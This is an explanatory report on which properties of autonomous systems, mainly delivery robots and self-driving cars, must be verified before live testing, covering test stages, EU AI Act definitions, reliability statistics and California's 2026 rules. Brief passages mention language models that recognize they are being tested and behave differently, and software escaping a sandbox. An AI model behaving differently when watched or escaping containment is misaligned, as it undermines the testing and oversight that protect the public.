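# What AI Systems Must Be Shown to Do Before Live Testing Begins

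## What is live testing, and what comes before it?

Live testing is the stage of development in which a system's actions can affect people, property or computer systems outside the test. Examples include testing a self-driving car on a city street with an engineer at the wheel, a drug in its first human volunteer, and a language model that can send real email. Earlier tests take place in settings where a failure should only take up the developer's time and damage the developer's equipment.

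A live environment is any setting where such outside effects are possible, regardless of its location. A fenced yard is live if the machine can drive through the fence, and a computer in a locked laboratory is live if it is connected to the internet.

Developers have to decide which properties of a system they must verify before live testing starts, called prerequisites, and which they may measure and improve during the test, called field-tuned properties. For a delivery robot, working brakes are an obvious prerequisite, but engineers can work out during the test how long the robot should wait behind a parked van before turning back. Many other properties are harder to classify.

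### From simulation to general use

Industries name their test stages differently, but the usual order has six steps: simulation or bench test, closed-course or sandbox test, silent trial, supervised live trial, unsupervised live trial, and general use. In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion proposal, summarized in *ADS* (2026) on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, requires evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests.

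An imaginary delivery robot can serve as an example. It is a six-wheeled box that weighs 40 kilograms when loaded with groceries. It travels on sidewalks at up to 6 kilometers an hour, a brisk walking pace, and has a radio link to a control room.

The robot is first tested in a simulation, a computer-generated environment where its control software steers a virtual robot past virtual pedestrians. Engineers can run the same crossing ten thousand times, changing the rain or the speed of an oncoming bicycle each time. They also put real parts on a workbench and break things on purpose, such as by unplugging a camera or cutting the power to a motor, to see how the system responds. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a British vocabulary for the field, calls this fault injection testing. The simulation can't hurt anyone and the bench tests can hurt only a technician, but the more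 serious danger is that an inaccurate simulator leads to an injury later. If its wet pavement has more grip than real wet pavement, a robot can pass the test and then slide into someone on the street. This is presumably why the UN rules hold virtual testing tools to strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports.

The next step is a closed-course test, a physical test on a site that keeps the public out. The robot drives around a yard with mock curbs, parked cars and a foam child on a rail. The people at risk are staff, who know about the robot and have chosen to be there. Software without a body is tested in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching outside systems. Testers can rely on a fence or a sandbox only if someone has checked it for gaps.

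In a silent trial (called shadow mode in driving), the system receives live data but its outputs affect nothing. An employee pushes the robot along a real sidewalk with its cameras running and its motors disconnected. The software computes and logs every turn and stop, and engineers later compare these commands with what the employee did. The robot's errors can't injure anyone at this step, though its cameras may record passers-by, which is a privacy problem. Because the robot doesn't carry out its commands, the log can't show how pedestrians would have reacted if it had.

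Live testing begins when the engineers reconnect the motors. In a supervised live trial, an attendant walks behind the robot with a stop button. The job is roughly that of BSI's "safety driver", who watches the surroundings, keeps the vehicle within its design limits, spots odd behavior and takes over when needed. Strangers are now at risk for the first time, such as a toddler, a man with a white cane, or a cyclist who swerves around the robot and into traffic, and probably nobody asked for their consent. How well the attendant can protect them depends partly on the robot's speed and the attendant's reaction time. At 6 kilometers an hour, the robot travels about 1.7 meters in the second an attendant might need to react, before the brakes engage. A careful team also writes down its abort criteria, the conditions under which it will end the test or not start it.

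In the next stage, an unsupervised live trial, the robot travels a handful of routes without an attendant while someone in the control room monitors several robots at once. It meets the same people on the sidewalk as before, but nobody is close enough to grab it, so it must handle the first few seconds of any problem by itself. The control room may not be much help in those seconds, because BSI defines remote assistance as covering information and advice but not immediate safety-critical interventions.

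General use exposes everyone in the cities concerned to the robot, and rare faults occur more often as the number of robots grows. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 100,000 kilometers, ten robots that each drive 10 kilometers a day will encounter it about once in three years, while ten thousand will encounter it daily. So measurement has to continue after deployment, and the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report real-world performance.

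Few projects go through these steps without going back. After a near miss on the street, engineers return to the simulator to recreate it. Regulators may require separate permits for the later steps, as California does for self-driving cars. Some fields lack a step. Drugs have no silent trial, because nobody can give a patient a drug and keep it from acting. Language models have steps of their own. In internal deployment, a developer's staff use a model for real work, which can already be live testing even though no customer has used the model. In a staged release, the developer gives access to more users, or to more of the model's abilities, at each stage. Unlike the robot, a language model may also recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

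### Where the EU AI Act draws the line

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as a temporary trial of a system for its "intended purpose" that takes place "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The trial must aim to gather reliable data and verify that the system conforms to the Act. A trial that meets the Act's conditions for such testing does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

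The definition matters because it helps determine whether the Act applies to a test. *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but adds that "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." For the robot, this most naturally means that the Act covers the two live trials but not the tests in the simulator and the fenced yard.

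The silent trial is hard to classify. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article in the health-care trade press, describes the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing as often blurred. A robot on a public sidewalk with its motors disabled is an example. The test isn't live, because the robot's outputs affect nothing, but the statutory definition of real-world testing depends on where the test happens, and a sidewalk is outside a laboratory. Whether this still counts as testing the robot "for its intended purpose" is debatable.

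A mismatch in the other direction may matter more. The definition describes a test that someone intends to run in the real world, so it fits badly when software escapes its sandbox and reaches a live environment without anyone having planned such a test.

A developer also can't stay exempt by keeping the product in-house. "Putting into service" includes supply for the developer's own use, so a grocer that builds the robot and has it carry real orders every day will at some point have put it into service.

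Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, real-world tests of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must meet conditions that include an approved test plan and a time limit. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the definition unchanged but allowed more developers to run such tests. Makers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices may now test under Article 60, and member states may set up a similar route for products such as cars and aircraft.

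### The basic vocabulary

Verification means checking a system against its written specification, while validation means checking that the system, including its specification, suits the job it will actually do. Engineers verify the robot by measuring whether it stops within the half meter its specification allows. They validate it by finding out whether half a meter is short enough for a toddler who steps out of a doorway. In machine learning and in Article 3, however, "validation data" help tune a model during development, and "testing data" are used to evaluate it independently.

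A claim that a robot is safe always applies to a particular operational design domain, because nobody can verify that it is safe everywhere. For an automated vehicle, this domain means the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its engineers designed it for. The delivery robot's domain might be paved sidewalks, in daylight, above freezing. BSI uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions the vehicle may actually meet where it will be deployed. The two can differ, for example if the town has cobblestones.

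A vehicle that cannot continue safely must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. For a robot with a failed camera, that could mean rolling to the edge of the sidewalk and locking its wheels. The right way to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In BSI's examples, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow town shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might stop where it is. The UN drafting papers use the term "mitigated risk condition", and a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs lists stopping in lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot as possible end states.

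Stopping is not always safe, though. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal in which the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft rules required no report when a vehicle reached this state in an unsafe location. A robot that stops in the middle of a crosswalk meets the definition but could still be hit by a truck.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The robot's safety case might contain the claim that it will not injure pedestrians on six named streets, the argument that it is slow enough to stop in time and light enough to do little damage if it doesn't, and the brake measurements as evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the same structure of claims, arguments and supporting evidence in the UN draft.

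"Sandbox" has two nearly opposite meanings. Software engineers use it for the isolated computing environment described above, such as a computer with a fake mail server, where a language model can send a thousand messages that reach nobody. In the AI Act, an "AI regulatory sandbox" is a legal framework in which an authority supervises a developer's work on a new system for a limited time, and that work may include tests in the real world. From here on, "sandbox" means the isolated computing environment.

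### Three things a check can verify

Some checks concern whether the system can stay safe by stopping, recognizing its limits or handing over to a person. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle developer has to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then hands control back to a driver or reaches a minimal risk condition. If the developer can't show enough, the guidance suggests narrowing the conditions further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, similarly has separate performance requirements for normal traffic, emergencies, the edges of the operational design domain, system failures and the final stop. A vehicle that does well in normal traffic could still do badly on the other requirements.

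Other checks measure how much harm the system could do if it misbehaved. For the robot, that depends largely on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 6 kilometers an hour, a 40-kilogram robot carries about 56 joules. If its motors could push it to 18 kilometers an hour, it would carry 500 joules, nine times as much. The check should therefore use the top speed the hardware allows, since a software speed limit might fail. For a language model, the corresponding check might be whether it can write a working cyberattack, even if it normally refuses to.

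The remaining checks cover the test arrangement around the system, which consists of the supervisor, the sandbox, the monitoring and the stop switch. These can get worse overnight even if nobody touches the system's code. For example, the supervisor may be tired, or a technician may have opened a network connection and forgotten about it.

People use the word "capabilities" for all of this, which causes confusion. Car engineers tend to mean the protective abilities. A technical report by ISO (2020), the international standards organization, derives its "capabilities of automated driving" from safety and security standards. The AI Act, by contrast, ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

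An assessment of what a system can do has to include its surroundings, because people and machines can take over each other's tasks. Under BSI's definition, either a human driver or the automated system may bring a vehicle to its minimal risk condition. Either the robot or its attendant can therefore provide the capability to stop safely. A robot that cannot recognize snow may still be fit for a supervised trial if the attendant can, but it would fail the same requirement without the attendant.

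A demand to "verify capabilities before live testing" could mean showing that a robot's brakes work, that its motors are weak, or that its attendant is awake. A high score isn't always good, because a stronger motor that gets the robot off the crosswalk sooner also lets it hit harder.

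## What makes a property a prerequisite rather than something to tune in the field?

A developer can't verify everything about a delivery robot before it goes out on the street, and doesn't need to. What matters is how much damage a property does the first time it fails, and whether there was a cheaper way to find out. Five questions sort most cases:

1. Does the safety of the live test depend on the property?
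2. Could its first failure do irreversible harm, or seriously harm people who did not agree to the risk?
3. Can the developer check it off-line, that is, in a simulation, on a bench, on a closed course or in a silent trial?
4. Would measuring it in the field take too much exposure?
5. Does improving it require field data?

A property is a prerequisite if the test's safety depends on it or if its first failure could do serious harm. How to verify it then depends on whether it can be checked offline and how much exposure a field measurement would take. A property can wait for the live test if it meets neither condition and mainly improves with field data. Most of the questions have their own sources, but neither their grouping nor this way of combining the answers comes from a published standard.

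### Where the questions come from

A live test can be safe even if the product isn't finished. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, outline a safety case for the test program itself. It has to account for the failures the developer expects during testing and for how well human supervisors handle such failures. A mediocre self-driving car may therefore be fit for testing, provided that the person at the wheel notices its mistakes and the car gives up control when that person steers. This makes the handover a prerequisite, whereas good lane-keeping becomes one only if no one is in the car to take over.

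The question about harm comes from the ethics of experiments. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions for such experiments from three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule). These include the ability and willingness to stop the experiment, containment of risks, and reversibility of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation.

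Medical researchers ask their subjects for informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that this carries over to technology. Nobody can list everyone a sidewalk robot might meet, and a duty to ask them all would give each of them a veto. With a new technology, the facts people need to give informed consent may not exist yet. He proposes instead that people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that people be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Withdrawing is difficult on a sidewalk because pedestrians would have to cross the road to avoid the robot.

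The commentary *Safety Drivers for Robocars* concedes that road tests put the public at risk, and compares them with letting teenagers learn to drive under an adult's supervision. The comparison is fair up to a point, but unlike a learner's bad habit, a software fault is present in every vehicle that runs the software.

Off-line checks matter because another of van de Poel's conditions is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. If a technician can find out on a bench that the brakes fade when hot, it is hard to justify a live test that might reveal this through a collision. When safety depends on a property that no off-line check can adequately test, the developer can narrow the live test until safety no longer depends on that property. For example, a team that doesn't know how its robot behaves in a crowd of schoolchildren can keep it away from schools when classes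 let out.

The question about exposure is statistical. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they kill no more people than human drivers do. No test program of the time could have covered that distance before launch.

The question about field data comes from no single source, but Kalra and Paddock give part of the reasoning. They regard extensive testing on public roads as essential to developing self-driving cars, because these cars meet conditions too varied to define and recreate in a laboratory, as engineers can for airbags. But this is a weak reason to skip steps, since a silent trial also produces field data.

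### Eight properties

The table applies the questions to eight properties of street robots, self-driving taxis and language models. The answers are judgments, and a different test setup could change some of them.

| Property | Test safety depends on it? | Serious harm at first failure? | Checkable off-line? | Too much exposure to measure live? | Needs field data to improve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
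| Emergency stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Prerequisite |
| Recognizing unfamiliar conditions | Yes, unless an attendant does it | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Prerequisite |
| Attendant's ability to catch failures | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Prerequisite |
| Limits on which accounts a language model can use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Prerequisite |
| Braking comfort in a taxi | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Field-tuned |
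| A chatbot's tone | No | Rarely | Partly | No | Yes | Field-tuned |
| Frequency of needless stops | Sometimes | Sometimes | Partly | No | Yes | Hard to place |
| Predicting what pedestrians will do | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Hard to place |

Recognizing unfamiliar conditions is a prerequisite even though engineers can't think of every condition to test. They can put snow, sand and fallen branches on the closed course and count how often a robot designed for dry sidewalks stops or requests help. If it drives through the snow without doing either, it isn't ready for live testing.

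Braking comfort and a chatbot's tone are easier cases, because passengers can rate a few hundred rides and users can say whether a chatbot is too chatty without anyone getting hurt. But both have a safety limit that the developer should check before live testing. Braking that throws a passenger out of the seat is a safety problem, and a chatbot that cheerfully agrees with someone in a mental-health crisis could do lasting harm.

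Needless stops affect safety as well as comfort. A robot that halts for a plastic bag annoys people, and on a fast road, a car that brakes for nothing may get hit from behind. But the easiest way to reduce needless stops is to make the robot less sensitive, which also makes it miss more real obstacles. The developer should therefore set in advance the share of real obstacles for which the robot must stop. Engineers can then tune the needless stops on the street, where they are frequent enough to count, as long as each new version first passes the obstacle check on the closed course.

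Predicting pedestrians is a hard case for a different reason. An error can injure a stranger, but the software needs data from real streets to improve. Employees on a closed course don't step in front of the robot while looking at their phones. A silent trial provides much of the missing data. The software logs where it expects each pedestrian to be two seconds later, and engineers compare that with where the person went.

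The silent trial can't show how people treat a robot that moves by itself. Some children, for example, jump in front of it to make it stop. The developer can require a minimum accuracy in the silent trial before the first live test, then keep the robot slow enough in that test to stop when a prediction is wrong. Accuracy can improve further in the field. Verifying a minimum level of a property before live testing and tuning the rest in the field probably works for many of the awkward cases.

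### How many successes are enough?

Suppose an emergency stop fails with probability p each time someone presses the button, and that each press is independent of the others. The chance that n presses in a row all work is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

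p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of runs of n trials would have no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons for runs of more than 30 patients and credits it to Hanley. A surgeon with 60 operations and no complications can rule out a complication rate above about 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use the same formula for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

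Kalra and Paddock calculate the exact number of consecutive successes needed as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the reliability to demonstrate. For 95% confidence and 99% reliability, the formula gives 298.1, so the engineers need 299 successful stops in a row. For 99.9% reliability, they need 2,995. If each stop takes two minutes to set up and record, 299 stops take about 10 hours and 2,995 take about 100, so either test is practical before a street trial.

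A reliability of 99% is also not very good. Suppose the attendant presses the button once a day during a 90-day trial. If the stop function is only 99% reliable, which is all that 299 successes can establish, there is a 60% chance that it fails at least once. At 99.9%, the chance is just under 9%. The developer has to decide which risk is acceptable before choosing the number of tests, and that depends on what else would stop the robot.

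The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the test conditions are representative. If an engineer presses the button 299 times on one dry morning with a full battery, every press tests nearly the same conditions, and a stop function that fails when the battery is low will pass every time. The engineer should vary the battery charge, temperature, slope, load and distance from the control room in roughly the proportions the robot will meet on its route.

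Assuming independence causes the same trouble when engineers add a backup. Two stop mechanisms that each fail once in 100 presses would fail together once in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. But if both use the same radio link, one dead link disables both. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the equivalent problem in software. Two versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Experiments found that the second version helps, but much less than independence would imply.

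### What a clean record can't establish

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft controls, nuclear plants and railways, where designers wanted extremely low failure rates. They considered a program that has run for t hours without failing. An observer with no prior opinion about its reliability should give it a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. The requirement in civil aviation was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For that observer to give the program even odds of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to run that long, about 114,000 years, without failing.

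Finding and fixing faults gets slower as well. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from about 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364, so the testers ran the system almost twelve times as long to make it less than four times as reliable. This happens because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare.

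A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault may be. If the stop button fails on the 200th press and the engineers change the code, the careful course is to restart the count from zero rather than add to the earlier 199 successes.

Test results also don't transfer from one setting to another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that there was no known method for using results from one environment to predict reliability in another. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. The usual formulas assume a constant failure rate and independent miles. Software updates and changing surroundings can violate these assumptions, though the results may still be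 useful approximations.

Simulation makes it practical to run many tests, but it doesn't remove doubt about whether a system is dependable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noting that faster computers allowed far more testing, but that the weak points were now the test equipment and the "oracle", the mechanism that judges whether each result is correct. If a simulator wrongly records a collision as a near miss, a million runs will contain the same mistake. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

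Engineers can still verify a stop function. It has to act when something else goes wrong, so they measure its probability of failure on demand, and a tester can create a demand by pressing a button. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate subsystems that are as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyze them for dangerous failures without analyzing everything else. But guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n formula, demonstrating even that rate takes about 30,000 successes in a row.

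### Deaths are too rare to measure first

Testers can't produce fatal crashes on demand, so the only direct way to measure a fatality rate is to drive and record the deaths that occur. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock use as their benchmark. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

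That figure is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. A fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer.

More common events require far fewer miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that their rate of reported injuries is at human level, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes.

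*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) reaches a similar order of magnitude for New York taxis. The city's 13,437 medallion taxis drove roughly 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A test would have to cover at least three times that distance, about 400 million miles, again assuming representative driving and random, independent faults.

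Events since then support the calculation. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, began commercial service in December 2018. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026), so it has very likely passed 275 million. But it accumulated those miles over almost eight years of carrying passengers. The total would also support a claim of a human-level fatality rate only if those miles included no deaths and the software had stayed much the same throughout. Even at 50 million miles a quarter, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

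Live operation can measure more common events reasonably well. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, the robotaxis had about 64 crashes over that distance and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives Waymo's own figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

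The choice of human benchmark can still distort such comparisons. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gives the example of comparing driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones.

A human-level fatality rate is therefore a poor prerequisite, even though the public cares about it, because no developer could meet it by test-driving before launch. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and will need other methods, including simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. In practice, a developer has to break the goal into behaviors that testers can trigger at will, such as stopping, detecting a person or handing over control.

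### Tests with a supervisor

During a supervised test, two things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt. The system makes a dangerous error, and the supervisor fails to correct it in time. This gives a simple formula:

harm rate = dangerous failure rate × chance that the supervisor misses the failure

A dangerous failure here means one that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. Koopman and Osyk discuss the same two factors.

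A car that fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles fails far too often to drive alone. If supervisors catch 99% of the failures, the test produces one crash per 100,000 miles. If they catch 99.9%, it produces one per million miles. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 526,000. With the same software, the car is therefore about five times as dangerous as an ordinary driver under the weaker supervisors and about half as dangerous under the better ones.

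Whether supervisors catch 99% or 99.9% of failures should be checked as carefully as the brakes. By the 3/n reasoning, a developer who claims 99.9% must show that supervisors caught 2,995 failures in a row. On the road, at one failure per 1,000 miles, collecting those would take about 3 million miles, and the early misses would be crashes. On a closed course, engineers can inject steering faults and record who reacts in time. But a driver on a test track expects trouble, so a fair test would have to put the fault in the third hour of an uneventful drive.

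The two factors are also linked. People pay less attention to a machine that rarely needs them, so supervisors may get worse as the car gets better. Suppose engineers improve the car tenfold, to one dangerous failure per 10,000 miles, but the supervisors become bored and catch 98% of failures instead of 99.9%. The harm rate then doubles, from one crash per million miles to one per 500,000. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away, fits this pattern.

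A developer therefore needs to check the supervisor's performance again after each large improvement in the software, which is when a team is most tempted to relax supervision.

### Failures that only the field reveals

Some failures never show up in preparation, so a developer might argue, with good reason, that long preparation only postpones finding them and delays the product for everyone who would benefit from it. Van de Poel starts from David Collingridge's "control dilemma". While a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Anticipation helps but will not remove all surprises. Zhao and colleagues add that even after a vast number of test scenarios, the remaining risk of a crash is unknown, because covering many scenarios is not the same as sampling them in the proportions of real traffic.

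But a small live test won't find the rare failures either. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues, citing the same researcher's work on IBM software, put the share above 60%. Ten robots running nonstop for a year have a 0.2% chance of encountering any particular fault this rare. If the software contains 500 such faults, the trial will reveal about one. Most of the others will appear only in general use, when thousands of robots are running.

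A small trial reveals the frequent surprises, many of which would also appear in a silent trial, where they hurt nobody. The strongest case for going live is that some surprises, such as the children who jump in front of the robot, depend on the system's own actions. These surprises are a good reason to hold a live test eventually, but not before the stop button has been tested.

If anything, unknown failures make the prerequisites more important, because a low top speed, a working stop function and an alert attendant can limit the consequences of faults that nobody predicted. These safeguards help only if the fault doesn't disable them too, which is another reason to keep the stop function separate from the driving software.

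Sources still disagree about how much a developer can achieve by starting small. Van de Poel recommends scaling up gradually to avoid large-scale harm and learn more, but *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) lists phased deployment among the "bootstrapping schemes" that won't work as developers hope, and calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe. The two positions are compatible if a small first phase is meant to limit damage, since it can't do much more than that for rare events. By the 3/n formula, a first phase of one million miles without a death only rules out fatality rates above about 300 per 100 million miles, which is 275 times the human rate.

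## What must a self-driving car show before it is tested on public roads?

California requires companies to introduce self-driving cars in stages. A company must test a car with a safety driver and then without one before it may deploy the car, which means running it outside a test program, for example as a paid taxi. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the current rules on April 28, 2026. Its announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. The rules also allow trucks of more than 10,000 pounds to go through the same stages for the first time.

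The requirements cover what the car can do, the arrangements around it, such as the driver or the communication link, and how much testing the company has already done. Nearly all the requirements for the car's abilities apply only after the first stage, when the company tests without a driver in the car.

### Before testing with a safety driver

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer, before testing on public roads, to have tested its vehicles under "controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable" each operational design domain it plans to use, and to have reasonably determined that they are safe to operate there. For a car meant for city streets at night, this implies closed-course tests at night. But the regulation doesn't specify the number of runs, the situations to test or a pass mark, so the manufacturer decides, for example, whether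 to include a test in which a pedestrian dummy steps out from between two parked cars.

The safety driver has to sit in the driver's seat, watch both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. Candidates must have held a valid license for three years without being at fault in a crash that injured someone. A conviction or license suspension in the past ten years for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs disqualifies them. Their training must cover the system's limits and include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver and practice recovering from hazardous situations.

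These rules are better at excluding bad drivers than inattentive ones. The sections on test drivers don't require a camera facing the driver or a second person in the car. They limit working hours only for drivers of heavy trucks, who are covered by the ordinary trucking rules. Oddly, a manufacturer that uses remote drivers must describe how it will assess and reduce their fatigue, although a person who sits for hours in a car that drives itself seems at least as likely to doze off.

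Since April, manufacturers have also needed a safety case at this first stage, arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The argument has to cover hardware and software faults, dangers that arise even when everything works as designed, risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity, and day-to-day operation. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department wants a description of how the evidence supports the argument, rather than all of the evidence, which could be "highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer can therefore judge whether the reasoning is coherent, but will have to accept many of the measurements without checking them.

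Finally, the manufacturer must show that it can pay damages of up to $5 million. This meets van de Poel's condition that people harmed by an experiment receive compensation, although it doesn't protect anyone from being hit.

### Before the driver gets out

To apply for a driverless testing permit, a manufacturer must have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, on public roads throughout the operational design domain. The minimum is 10,000 miles for vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles an hour or less, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. A truck company may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states if the conditions there are comparable.

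The manufacturer must certify that the car can drive without anyone in the driver's seat, that its software is designed to obey traffic law in the conditions it is meant to operate in, and that the car is designed to detect and respond to emergency vehicles. The application must list the conditions the car can't handle and explain how it recognizes them, including when the weather has become too bad. It must also explain how the car reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it makes a controlled stop if a fault is so serious that the usual fallback fails too.

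Several of these certifications concern the car's design rather than its measured performance. A company can truthfully certify that its car is designed to yield to fire engines even if the car fails to do so one time in a hundred. The permit application does require road data, including collisions, hard braking and system failures, but no figure in that data automatically leads to a permit refusal.

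The other new requirements cover communication between the car, remote staff and emergency officials. The company must provide a communication link to remote staff, with a backup network and constant monitoring, and a plan for what the car does if the link fails. Since July 2026, companies running vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less have had to certify that staff will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to order its fleet out. A car at 25 miles an hour travels 1,100 feet in 30 seconds, so remote staff can help once a car has stopped, but the car must handle the moments before that by itself.

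Police and firefighters need to know how to approach a car with nobody in it, so the manufacturer must publish a plan explaining how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to immobilize it and cut the power, where to cut the body open, and how to move it off the road. The manufacturer must also train the emergency services in its area. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected when a revised draft dropped an exterior indicator that would have shown first responders when the car was going to stay stopped. The adopted text requires an indicator only inside the cabin, where it is of little use to a firefighter approaching from behind.

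### Before deployment

Before deployment, a driverless car must be tested for another 50,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, and a heavy truck for another 500,000, according to the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, puts the total for the two phases at a minimum of 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one, including 200,000 in California.

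Before deployment, the manufacturer must also certify that the car is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside its operational design domain. This requirement seems to belong one stage earlier, before driverless testing. A driverless test car already needs some way to safely stop driving when conditions exceed its limits, but that is a weaker guarantee. Compliance with the stronger one is easy to check on a closed course, and a car that drives itself out of its domain with no one aboard is as dangerous during a test as it is after deployment.

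The DMV approves the application if it concludes from the company's testing that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

| Requirement | First needed for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests under controlled conditions | Testing with a driver | Accumulated experience |
| Screened and trained safety driver | Testing with a driver | Surrounding arrangement |
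| Proof of ability to pay damages | Testing with a driver | Surrounding arrangement |
| Safety case | Testing with a driver | Argument covering all three kinds |
| 50,000 miles with a driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) | Driverless testing | Accumulated experience |
| Obeying traffic law within the domain | Driverless testing | System ability |
| Detecting emergency vehicles | Driverless testing | System ability |
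| Reaching a minimal risk condition | Driverless testing | System ability |
| Communication link and remote staff | Driverless testing | Surrounding arrangement |
| Plan and training for police and firefighters | Driverless testing | Surrounding arrangement |
| 50,000 driverless miles (500,000 for heavy trucks) | Driverless deployment | Accumulated experience |
| Inability to drive itself outside the domain | Deployment | System ability |

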